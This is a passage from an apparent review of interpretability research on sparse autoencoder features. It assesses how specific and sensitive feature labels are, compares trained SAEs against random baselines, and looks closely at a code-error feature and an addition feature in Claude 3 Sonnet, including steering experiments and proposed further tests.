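Templeton and colleagues measured specificity more directly for some features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, to rate from 0 to 3 how well passages that activated a feature matched its description.

| Score | Relation between the description and the passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The description relates to the passage only vaguely, or to a part far from the activating text |
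| 2 | The description fits the activating text loosely, or fits the words near it |
| 3 | The description clearly identifies the activating text |

Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features. One was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The others were active on discussions of neuroscience and related research; popular tourist attractions, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel; and transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. For all four, strong activations fitted the description closely, and weaker ones fitted it less well. The researchers also checked some of the ratings by hand.

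Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because their interpretations were straightforward, which makes automated rating more reliable. They warn that the four don't represent the SAEs as a whole, and they found more abstract features harder to assess with numbers. The rubric therefore provides the best evidence for the features whose sophistication is least in question, and it has no level for complexity.

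To assess ordinary features, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on unseen text. The features scored significantly higher than the neurons and also did better on the specificity rubric. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most weren't copies of neurons. These results support using SAEs over neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, which makes them fairly easy to outscore.

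### What weak activations do to a label

Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, which led a critic on a public forum to object to the Golden Gate Bridge label. The critic argued that, by the report's own ratings, the median passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, so the label describes the feature only when it is most strongly active. The critic also noted that the steering experiment held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, which doesn't show what it does at a tenth of its maximum.

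Templeton and colleagues had offered several possible explanations for the weak activations in their report. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. The feature may activate strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, such as other landmarks in San Francisco. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or features whose directions aren't quite at right angles may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low strengths.

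Their main reply was that very weak activations probably don't matter much. They had seen that setting the weakest ones to zero could improve specificity without substantially increasing reconstruction error. They also argued that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most.

Both sides can be right because the share of activations that a label fits can differ from the share of total activity it covers. Suppose a feature has 100 activations on text about the bridge at a strength of 10 and 900 on other text at a strength of 0.5. The label fits only 10% of the activations, but those account for 1,000 of the 1,450 units of total activity, or 69%. The label is useful for explaining a passage where the feature is strongly active, but it leaves out almost a third of what the feature contributes overall.

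Some weak activations suggest that a feature is more abstract than its label. Templeton and colleagues found that the transport feature is weakly active on assembly instructions that say which holes to put particular parts through. This could be noise, or the feature could represent passage through something in general, with tunnels and trains as the clearest cases. If so, an explanation score for "transport infrastructure" would still count the assembly instructions as errors.

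### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

The rubric starts from text on which a feature is already active, so it can't measure sensitivity. The usual explanation score barely tests sensitivity either. Suppose a feature for harmful requests is active on one in ten of them, and one passage in 1,000 contains such a request. Only about one in 20 sets of 50 random inactive passages would include a missed request. The explanation could therefore score close to 1 even though the feature misses 90% of harmful requests.

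Besides the difficulty of finding an unbiased sample of text about a concept, Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature may represent something more specific than researchers can tell from its examples. The feature will then be inactive on text that fits the label but not the narrower concept. They expect this problem to get worse as features become more abstract.

The researchers made one basic check. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features on every sentence. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on English. But each sentence names the bridge and defines it, so the check doesn't show whether the feature would activate on a description that omits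 the name.

Anthropic soon found cases where sensitivity was poor. Its *Circuits Updates* (August 2024) describes a test based on pairs of sentences. A language model wrote one sentence that involved a concept and another that was as similar as possible without it. If a feature was active on only one of the two, Claude had to predict which one from the feature's top examples. The researchers had noticed that a feature was often active on one text and not another even when its label fitted both equally well. For example, a "flower" feature might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. They concluded that either the features or the labels were imprecise. The notes are informal and don't report how often features behaved this way.

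### Testing features on new text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to test the sensitivity of thousands of features without labels. They ran 2 million tokens through the model and collected 15 passages for each feature: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled so that stronger activations were more likely to be chosen. They cut each passage to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side, then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like these passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

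The researchers left descriptions out of the prompt because, in early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. From reading samples, they believe the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. So a description can be good enough for a judge to tell active passages from random ones, but still too imprecise to help produce new passages that activate the feature.

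Tian and colleagues ran their main test on an SAE with about 1 million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Most of these had good sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but those 82 are about 6% of the well-explained features.

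Some of the 82 features may have scored low by chance, because each score is based on only ten texts. If the ten texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, and almost never 0.2 or less. Chance is therefore a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest features.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators judged 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real ones. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. The sample is small and one author helped with the annotation, but the failures clearly weren't due to irrelevant text. The check can't rule out that a feature depends on something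 people don't notice. A feature with low sensitivity may arbitrarily miss some relevant texts, or it may respond to a narrower concept that nobody has identified.

The 6% figure may not hold for sophisticated features, because the test excluded many of the features most likely to be sophisticated. A feature had to be active on at least 15 passages in the 2 million tokens, which removed rare concepts. It also had to stay active on at least 90% of its shortened passages. The hypothetical "she" feature would fail that condition because it depends on text sixty tokens earlier. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favoured simpler features.

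Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven SAE designs they tested. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active there.

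Features can also divide a concept by context. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found two features in Pythia-160M that were active on different determiners, one mostly on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the features were active at 316 and 57 positions, with only seven in common. Yet their directions were similar, and pushing the model along either one had much the same effect on a later prediction. Each feature would have low sensitivity to determiners as a class, but a low score for one feature doesn't show that the model lacks the broader concept.

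### Transformers with random weights

If explanation scores reflected learned concepts, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on several versions of it:

- The model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each set of weights kept its original mean and variance.
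- The same, except that the model kept its original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and judged them by fuzzing. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

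In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the explanation scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations similarly well for trained and randomized models. The gap in explanation scores was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, where the scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

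The control suggests why random models score so well. The word "triangle" normally enters a model as the same vector each time. Random layers transform that vector in a consistent way, so an SAE can still find a direction for "triangle". A language model can then describe the feature correctly, and the judge can use that description to predict when the feature is active. In the control, "triangle" has a different vector at each occurrence, so the SAE has no consistent direction to find. Heap and colleagues also showed with small artificial examples that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their input, or even increase it. They left open which effect explains the results in language models.

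Token entropy did separate the trained models from the randomized ones. Features in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in randomized models stayed close to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone wouldn't be enough to show that features are sophisticated, because the control had it too. Only the trained models combined good explanation scores with entropy that increased in later layers.

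Heap and colleagues' result is about the scores, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They note that a random network still performs a simple kind of computation, which an SAE might describe accurately. They also cite a contrary result from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because individual words are rare and closely tied to meaning, which isn't necessarily true of useful ideas in chess. Another likely reason is that the chess study compared features with concepts the researchers had defined in advance, so a feature for a single token couldn't do well merely by being easy to describe.

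### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They trained three versions, each with a different limit on what the SAE could learn. In the frozen-decoder version, each feature's direction was random and stayed fixed during training. In the soft-frozen version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine what activates each feature were random, and the SAE learned only the thresholds and the decoder.

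The researchers trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. They calculated explanation scores for 200 random features from each SAE. In their summary, the random baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs 0.90. For a design called BatchTopK, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. These scores come from a single training run, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 may overstate or understate the real difference.

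The comparison is less damaging than it first appears. An explanation score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In the soft-frozen version, the encoder was free to learn, so the SAE could still learn features that respond to coherent sets of text. Only the frozen-encoder version kept the encoder random, and its results were much worse. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, a modest threshold when guessing gives 0.5.

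Even random encoder weights produced some features that a language model could describe. Some features in the frozen SAEs also looked abstract. In the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder versions, these included terms for measurements and quantities, expressions about future deadlines, and words for kindness and other good traits. However, these SAEs took their input from a trained model. If that model places texts about deadlines close together, a random direction may happen to pick out that region. Such a feature would reflect something the model learned, even though training the SAE contributed little to finding it.

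Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on three other measures. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy is how well the single best feature identifies a known concept, such as the language of a text. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing others. The results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B were as follows, averaged over three runs:

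| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across 30 comparisons covering different models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong for these measures. With three runs per SAE, some real differences may not have reached significance.

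Explained variance separates the SAEs most reliably, but it isn't a good test of whether their features are real. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

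This problem also affects Anthropic's 2024 tests, because its researchers chose which interpretability measures to trust partly by checking that scores improved as the SAE's loss fell. They expected a lower loss to mean better features. But if an SAE can do well on reconstruction and sparsity and still miss most of the true directions, this check is only weak evidence that a measure is reliable.

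Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They propose that new designs should clearly beat the random baselines. That is a reasonable minimum, although a design could meet it by finding more single-token features.

### Descriptions that pass when they are wrong

Zhang and Wang identify another weakness in the scores. Suppose a feature is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens, and its description covers only Socrates. A random sample of test passages will probably mention neither, so the judge predicts that the feature is inactive everywhere and gets a perfect score. Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, as Korznikov and colleagues did, largely fixes this. Even then, if 90% of the active passages mentioned Socrates, a judge that missed only the Los Angeles passages would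 score 0.95.

In Zhang and Wang's alternative, the judge ranks three passages, one each from the feature's low, middle and high activations. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, so guessing gives about 17%. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and another that swapped the high and middle activations. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, for 67 with scoring by predicted strength, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no tests and fuzzing. The tests researchers commonly use would therefore often fail to distinguish a feature that is strongly active on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other monuments from one with the opposite pattern.

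Zhang and Wang then used the ranking test on more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. They grouped the features by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total activity that a feature accounts for. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. Zhang and Wang conclude that dominant features are more likely to be polysemantic, and that evaluations which count every feature equally hide this. Tests on artificial data with known concepts also support this conclusion. But the gap in scores is small. It appeared in 65% of the SAEs, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant difference. A lower score could also mean that a feature has a single meaning that is hard to put into words.

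### What a score can contribute

A meaningful feature can still get a low explanation score. Tian and colleagues found that features with low explanation scores but high sensitivity generally seemed interpretable, and they attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test. Sophisticated features may be especially likely to score low, because their descriptions are harder to write and to apply. Keeping only the highest-scoring features could therefore leave researchers with a simpler set than they started with.

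An explanation score can be evidence of a feature's complexity if researchers compare it with the score of a simpler description on text where the two descriptions disagree. For example, they could test the "return" feature on four groups of 25 passages: code that returns a value using the word, code that returns a value without it, prose that contains the word, and text with neither. If the feature represents returning a value, the description "returning a value" will be right on all 100 passages, and "the word return" will be right on 50. If the feature only detects the word, the scores will be reversed. If it is active on the word only in code, each description will be right on 75, and researchers will need a third description.

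## What did two programming features in Claude 3 Sonnet show?

Templeton and colleagues tested two programming features from the smallest of their three SAEs, which had about 1 million features. One was active on errors in code and the other on functions that add numbers. The tests show that neither feature depends on a single word. They don't show whether the first represents a fault in a program or the error message that usually follows one. They also don't show whether the second represents addition or only a plus sign that the model has traced through the code.

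### From a misspelt variable to errors in code

The first prompt was a record of an interactive Python session, in which Python runs each command as soon as the user enters it. The user defines a function to add two numbers called "left" and "right", but the line that returns the result misspells "right" as "rihgt". The user then calls the function with 1 and 2, which would cause an error because no variable called "rihgt" exists. One feature was active almost continuously from "rihgt" onwards. The prompt contained no error message, so the feature wasn't responding to a word such as "Traceback".

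That result left open whether the feature was specific to Python, active on misspellings of any kind, or active only on misspellings in code. Templeton and colleagues tested these possibilities in turn.

They first wrote the same faulty function in C and in Scheme, and the feature was active on both. Scheme is more informative because it looks so different from Python. It puts the operator first, so the correct sum would be (+ left right). The features they found for elements of Python's syntax carried over to some extent to related languages such as Java, but not to distant ones such as Haskell. The researchers expected more abstract features to span more languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

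Next, they tested misspellings in ordinary English. The feature was inactive on one example, a request for help with directions that included "turn left" and "turn rihgt". This is a good control because it keeps both the misspelling and the nearby word "left". However, the directions were in a chat message to an assistant, a format absent from the SAE's training text, while the faulty functions were in plain records of programming sessions. This difference is probably not why the feature was inactive, since other features from these SAEs were active on chat messages. Putting the faulty function into the same kind of message would show whether the format matters.

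The feature was also active on two prompts with no misspelling, which ruled out the remaining possibility that it responded only to misspellings in code. In one, the user divides 1 by 0. In the other, the user defines a function that prints a message a given number of times, then calls it to print "hello" −1 times.

Templeton and colleagues then read text on which the feature was active. They found programs that wrote past the end of an array, added a string to a number, wrote to a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing), exited with an error code, or asserted something false, such as that 1 equals 2. They concluded that the feature represents a wide range of errors in code.

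The examples from existing text are weaker evidence than the prompts the researchers wrote. Several of the published top examples contain names that reveal the error, such as "thisFunctionCrashes", "undefinedVariable", "notAValidPythonModule" and "hahahaICrash", evidently because people wrote the code to demonstrate a failure. A feature that responded to words about crashing would be active on much of this code, even if it represented nothing about how the program works. The researchers' own prompts contain no such words, so a response to those words can't explain why the feature is active on them.

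### Steering the code error feature

To find out what the feature does in the model, Templeton and colleagues steered it in both directions.

In the first experiment, the prompt contained the addition function without the misspelling, and the correct output was 3. With the feature held at three times its maximum observed activation, Sonnet instead produced an error message ending in "TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'", which would mean that Python can't add two integers.

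The details of this message suggest that steering produced a generic error message that didn't describe any actual fault. Python can add integers. The message also located the problem in a file called "add.py", although the prompt was an interactive session with no such file. Without steering, Sonnet wrote an accurate error message for the misspelt function, referring to the interactive session and identifying "rihgt" as an undefined name. The feature may therefore represent that something is wrong, while other parts of the model's activity represent what is wrong.

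Templeton and colleagues got Sonnet to write buggy code using a different feature, one that was active on security vulnerabilities. When they set this feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. They report no test of whether the code error feature also makes the model write bugs.

In the second experiment, they used the misspelt function and held the code error feature at minus five times its maximum. Sonnet then gave the output 3, which the function would have returned without the bug.

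This is a much stronger intervention than turning the feature off. If $a$ is the feature's current activation, $c$ is the value at which the researchers hold it, and $\mathbf{d}$ is its direction, scaled to length 1, steering changes the model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Suppose the feature is at its maximum, $m$, on "rihgt". Ablation sets $c$ to 0, which moves the vector by $m$ against the feature's direction. Setting $c$ to $-5m$ moves it by $6m$, and also moves the vector by $5m$ at every token where the feature was inactive and ablation would change nothing. The SAE never assigns a negative activation, so the model was in a state that this feature doesn't normally produce.

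Templeton and colleagues generally had to set features to values outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, whereas steering changes only one. That is plausible, but using such values means the experiment doesn't show whether the feature is necessary at its normal strength. Sonnet might still have reported the error if they had merely set the feature to zero.

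In the third experiment, the researchers again held the feature at minus five times its maximum, but ended the prompt with an extra ">>>", which Python displays when it is ready for a new command. Sonnet rewrote the function with "right" spelt correctly and then called it. Templeton and colleagues describe this behavior as "somewhat delicate" because it depended on details of the prompt, but they still took it as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs.

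The rewriting is harder to interpret than the other two results. If negative steering made Sonnet treat the faulty function as correct, there would be no need to rewrite it. The steering may instead have made correct code more likely in Sonnet's next output. Sonnet might also have corrected the function without steering, since programmers often retype a command after a mistake. The researchers' unsteered comparison is an error message, which looks like the continuation of a prompt without the extra ">>>". Several unsteered continuations of the exact prompt would show how much of the correction was due to the feature.

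A further experiment suggests that the direction was hard to find by simpler means. To get a direction without an SAE, Templeton and colleagues took one or two examples of a concept and of its absence, and subtracted the model's average activity on one set from its average activity on the other. They tried this for seven concepts on which feature steering had worked. For five of them, including code errors, they couldn't steer the model usefully. They tuned the steering strength by hand and judged the results informally, and they caution that directions based on more examples might do as well as features or better.

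### What else could the code error feature represent?

The most serious alternative explanation is that the feature represents an upcoming error message. In the Python and Scheme prompts, the user calls the faulty function, so the next line should be an error message. In the C prompt, the user compiles the program, which should also fail. The explanation also fits the division by zero and the misspelling in English directions, since only the division produces an error message. The first two steering results fit just as well, since raising the feature produced an error message and lowering it prevented one.

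The result wouldn't be trivial even if the feature represented a coming error message, because Sonnet must detect that something is wrong with the misspelt function to predict that message. But other parts of the model would have detected the fault, and the feature would use their output. Researchers would therefore learn little from the feature about how Sonnet represents the fault itself.

The prompt with −1 repetitions is the best existing evidence against this alternative. Templeton and colleagues call it invalid input, but Python runs the loop zero times and prints nothing, without an error message. So the feature was active on questionable input that Python would accept. However, Sonnet might have wrongly predicted an error message, in which case the result would fit both labels. The researchers don't show what Sonnet predicted would come next.

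Some of the examples from existing text are evidence in the other direction. Exiting with an error code is often correct behavior, because it signals to other programs that a task failed, so the code itself may have no fault. A label such as "something goes wrong here" might fit the feature better than "errors in code".

A narrower alternative is that the feature responds to names that have not appeared before. In the faulty function, "left" and "right" both appear in the first line, but "rihgt" does not. A simple program could catch this kind of bug in all three languages by keeping a list of names, as many code editors do. However, this alternative can't explain the feature's activity on 1 / 0, which contains no names.

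But one feature could respond to several simple cues, such as undefined names, a zero after a division sign, a negative number where a count belongs, and the word "crash". Together these cues would help predict errors, and a person reading the examples would probably label the feature "errors in code". The division test shows that the feature responds to something besides misspellings, but not that it ignores a misspelling when one is present.

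The table below compares the tests with four possible labels. The last two tests are proposals. Templeton and colleagues didn't report them in the main text or the appendices.

| Test | Result | Fault in the code | Error message to come | Undefined name | Misspelling in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rihgt" by mistake in a function | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| "rihgt" in English directions | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
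| 1 / 0 | Active | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Printing "hello" −1 times | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Proposed: "rihgt" as a valid name | Not tested | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Proposed: a bug that raises no error | Not tested | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

In the first proposed test, the function would take "left" and "rihgt" as inputs and return their sum, so the program would work despite the misspelling. If the feature were still active on "rihgt", part of its response in the original prompt would be due to the misspelling. If it were inactive, the researchers would know that the feature depends on whether the name is defined.

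The second proposed test needs a program that runs normally but gives the wrong answer. For example, a function called "largest" could return the smallest number in a list. This test is demanding because only the function's name, or a comment about its purpose, would show that returning the smallest number is a mistake. A feature for faults should be active, while a feature for upcoming error messages should not. Researchers would also need to check that Sonnet can find the bug when asked. If it can't, an inactive feature would be weak evidence about the label.

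Another test would hide the zero. One program could set d to 5 − 5 and then divide 1 by d, while a second program sets d to 5 − 4, which makes the division valid. Neither program has a zero next to the division sign, so only a model that works out the value of d could tell them apart. The reverse test would use 1 / 0.5, which is valid but contains the characters "1 / 0". A feature that passed both tests would be much harder to explain as a collection of familiar patterns.

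Even a feature that reliably detects code errors wouldn't necessarily show that the model can recognize correct code. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found directions that predicted errors fairly well (F1 score of 0.821) but predicted correct code poorly (0.504).

### The addition feature

The second feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues tested it with functions called "foo" and "bar", placeholder names that don't indicate what a function does. The feature was active on "bar" when the function returned x + y but not when it returned x * y. It was also active at the end of any function definition that implemented addition.

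This comparison rules out a feature for the word "bar" or for function names in general, but not one that activates whenever a plus sign has appeared earlier in the text. Another test addresses that possibility.

In this test, "foo" added its inputs and "goo" multiplied them. A third function, "bar", only passed its inputs to "foo" in one version of the code and to "goo" in the other. The feature was active on "bar" when it called "foo" and inactive when it called "goo". Both versions contained the same plus and multiplication signs and defined the same three functions in the same order, and the code inside "bar" differed by a single letter.

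This is stronger evidence than any single activation test of the code error feature. The model must have connected "bar" with "foo", and "foo" with the operation inside it, because neither a list of tokens nor a general impression that the program involves addition can explain the result.

The model could have done this in a few simple steps. After reading the definition of "foo", the model represents at that position that "foo" adds. When it reaches "foo" inside the definition of "bar", attention can copy that information forward. At the end of "bar", the model can then represent "bar" as a function that adds, and copy this information again when the program calls "bar". Each step requires only one lookup. The feature's activity at the end of definitions fits this account, but Templeton and colleagues didn't trace the steps. Researchers could test the account with longer chains, in which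 one function calls another, which calls a third, and so on. The model would presumably fail at some length, and it would be informative to see whether the feature and the model's answers failed at the same length.

The researchers also checked whether the feature contributes to the output. When they asked Sonnet to execute code that involved an addition function, the feature was among the ten with the strongest attributions. Its activation alone wouldn't have shown that it contributed. In two other case studies in their report, the correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was only 0.12, far lower than for attribution. In one of those cases, the ten features with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the strongest attributions, but only three of the ten most active.

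The attribution result is therefore good evidence that the feature matters when active at its normal strength, which steering can't establish. But Templeton and colleagues don't report the feature's exact rank, its share of the total effect or the other nine features. Attribution also depends on which alternative answer the researchers compare with the real one. In another case study, some alternatives brought up features with no obvious connection to the answer.

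Finally, they steered the addition feature on code that contained no addition. In the prompt, they defined "foo" as a function that multiplies its inputs, called it with 1 and 2, and asked for the output. Without steering, Sonnet correctly explained that 1 times 2 is 2. With the feature held at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that "foo" returns the sum of its inputs.

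The answer 3 alone would be weak evidence, because 3 also follows 1 and 2 in a count, so steering might have made it more likely for a reason unrelated to addition. That is less plausible because Sonnet also called the result a sum. But the researchers kept the feature's activation high throughout, including while Sonnet wrote its explanation, so a feature that simply favored words such as "sum" could have produced the explanation directly. Larger numbers would make a better test. If "foo" multiplied 17 by 26 and the steered model answered 43, it would have had to add the two numbers, since neither counting nor a preference for the word "sum" leads to 43.

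### What else could the addition feature represent?

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the feature represents the function of addition as the model performs it. They compare it to the function vectors described by Todd and colleagues, which are directions that can make a model carry out a particular task. The main alternative is that the feature represents a plus sign, either in the function itself or in another function that it calls. The model would still have to follow references through a program, but the feature would represent something about the program's text rather than what the program does.

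Code can add without a plus sign or use a plus sign without adding numbers. The following tests use these two cases and are again proposals that don't appear in the report or its appendices. In the first, a function returns x − (−y), which equals x + y but contains neither a plus sign nor a word for addition. A feature for addition should be active on the function's name. In the second, a function returns x + y but receives two pieces of text, which Python joins, so "ab" and "cd" become "abcd". A feature for numerical addition should be inactive.

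A function that multiplies by repeated addition, starting with a total of zero and adding x to it y times, would be a harder case. Each step adds, but the function as a whole multiplies. If the feature were active inside the loop and inactive on the function's name, it would be representing the operation at the right level in each place.

A function's name could also influence the feature. The names "foo" and "bar" don't describe what a function does, so they can't explain the original results. But those results don't show what the feature would do if the name didn't match the code. Most real functions have informative names, so a model trained on ordinary code could learn to rely on the name and use the code only when the name is uninformative.

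There is good evidence that language models rely heavily on names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, changed the names in programs without changing what the programs did. They replaced some with neutral placeholders such as "func0" and "var0", and others with names from an unrelated program. They asked models to match code with descriptions, search for code, summarize it and complete it. The models generally did worse when the names were uninformative or misleading. With misleading names, their outputs often moved toward what the names suggested. The effect was smaller in a test where the models could infer the answer from nearby code.

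Shen and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and neither the prompt changes nor the additional training they tried removed the effect. Their results show why the addition feature needs to be tested with a misleading name, but not that the feature depends on names, because they didn't study SAE features or Claude 3 Sonnet.

The proposed test uses a function called "add" that returns x * y. The program would call it with 3 and 4, which have a sum of 7 and a product of 12. Researchers should record both the feature's activity and Sonnet's answer, because the activity alone would be ambiguous.

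| Addition feature | Sonnet answers 12 | Sonnet answers 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "add" | The feature follows the name, but the answer doesn't | The name has probably misled the model, and the feature matches what the model computes |
| Inactive on "add" | The feature follows the code | The model adds without this feature |

If the feature were active and Sonnet answered 7, that would count against the claim that Sonnet understood the program. It would still support the interpretation of Templeton and colleagues, because their claim is about the operation the model performs. Names can mislead people too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which programmers formed false first impressions from misleading cues in code. It is more useful to ask whether the model corrects itself when the code contradicts the name.

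### How much the two features can establish

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say they haven't shown that the code error feature covers all errors, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of errors. They also say they lack rigorous ways to check whether features faithfully capture the model's computations. A feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, they add, though they had seen no evidence of this.

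*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives one example for most of the tests and no success rates. Each example could be a lucky one, so the results are best understood as demonstrations that the features can behave in these ways. Claude 3 Opus rated the specificity of four simpler features but neither of these two, so there is no estimate of how often the code error feature is active on working code or inactive on broken code.

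The critic who objected to the Golden Gate Bridge label raises this problem in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, imagining the code error feature as an alarm that shuts down an AI. The critic argues that the alarm would go off too often because the feature is active on many things that aren't code errors. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors. The post gives no figures for this feature, so the size of the problem is unknown. The objection is reasonable, though, because a feature can respond correctly to a few chosen bugs and still detect errors poorly in ordinary code.

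A reply to the post raises the opposite possibility, that weak activations of other features might also carry information about code errors. The commenter takes the negative steering result as evidence against this, because ablating one feature was enough to make Sonnet predict a normal output. But the experiment held the feature at minus five times its maximum rather than ablating it. This moves the model's activity far enough to cancel contributions from other features that point in a similar direction, so the result is compatible with Sonnet representing the error in several places.

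The choice of SAE also affects what "the code error feature" is. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest. The code error feature could divide in the same way, perhaps into features for undefined names, wrong types and invalid memory addresses. Templeton and colleagues don't say whether either programming feature has a counterpart in the larger SAEs. The forum critic roughly tallied 22 other features from the smallest SAE and found related ones in the largest for only seven, although the published lists the critic used may have been incomplete. If the broad code error feature exists only at one SAE size, its breadth may partly depend on how many features that SAE had.

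Whether such features amount to understanding depends on what understanding requires. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing through a single representation. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such representations into particular facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a compact rule that unifies many facts instead of memorizing them separately.

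The code error feature fits the first level best, because it responds to both a misspelt variable in Scheme and a division by zero in Python. The addition feature partly fits the second level, because the function "bar" adds only in one particular program, and the feature's activity changes when that program changes. Neither result reaches the third level. A feature can be active on every function that adds without showing how the model calculates a sum or whether it has a general method.

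Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a stricter requirement from other philosophers, that a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's behavior and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Beckmann and Queloz regard steering as evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge feature plays such a role. Steering a feature far beyond its normal range shows that it can influence the output, but the model's success depends on what the feature does within that range. Attribution provides some evidence of what the addition feature does within its normal range. Templeton and colleagues report neither attribution nor ablation for the code error feature, so it is unknown whether Sonnet would stop noticing the misspelt variable without it.

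## Have later studies found features that track what a program does?

Later studies have found that language models' activations contain information about what programs do. The best evidence comes from probes, which can combine every dimension of the activations. The individual SAE features that researchers have tested carry much less of this information.

A feature that is active on code could be tracking the presence of code, the code's syntax, or what the code does when it runs. Suppose a Python file has a loop containing the line `total = total + x`. A feature for Python would be active throughout the file. A feature for syntax might be active on assignments or plus signs. A feature for what the program does might be active on `total` because that variable accumulates a sum.

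Features that only identify code are easy to find. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported single neurons in Pythia models that distinguish Python code from other text. Keywords and indentation are enough to recognize Python, so these neurons need no information about what a program does.

### Predicting whether a program will pass its tests

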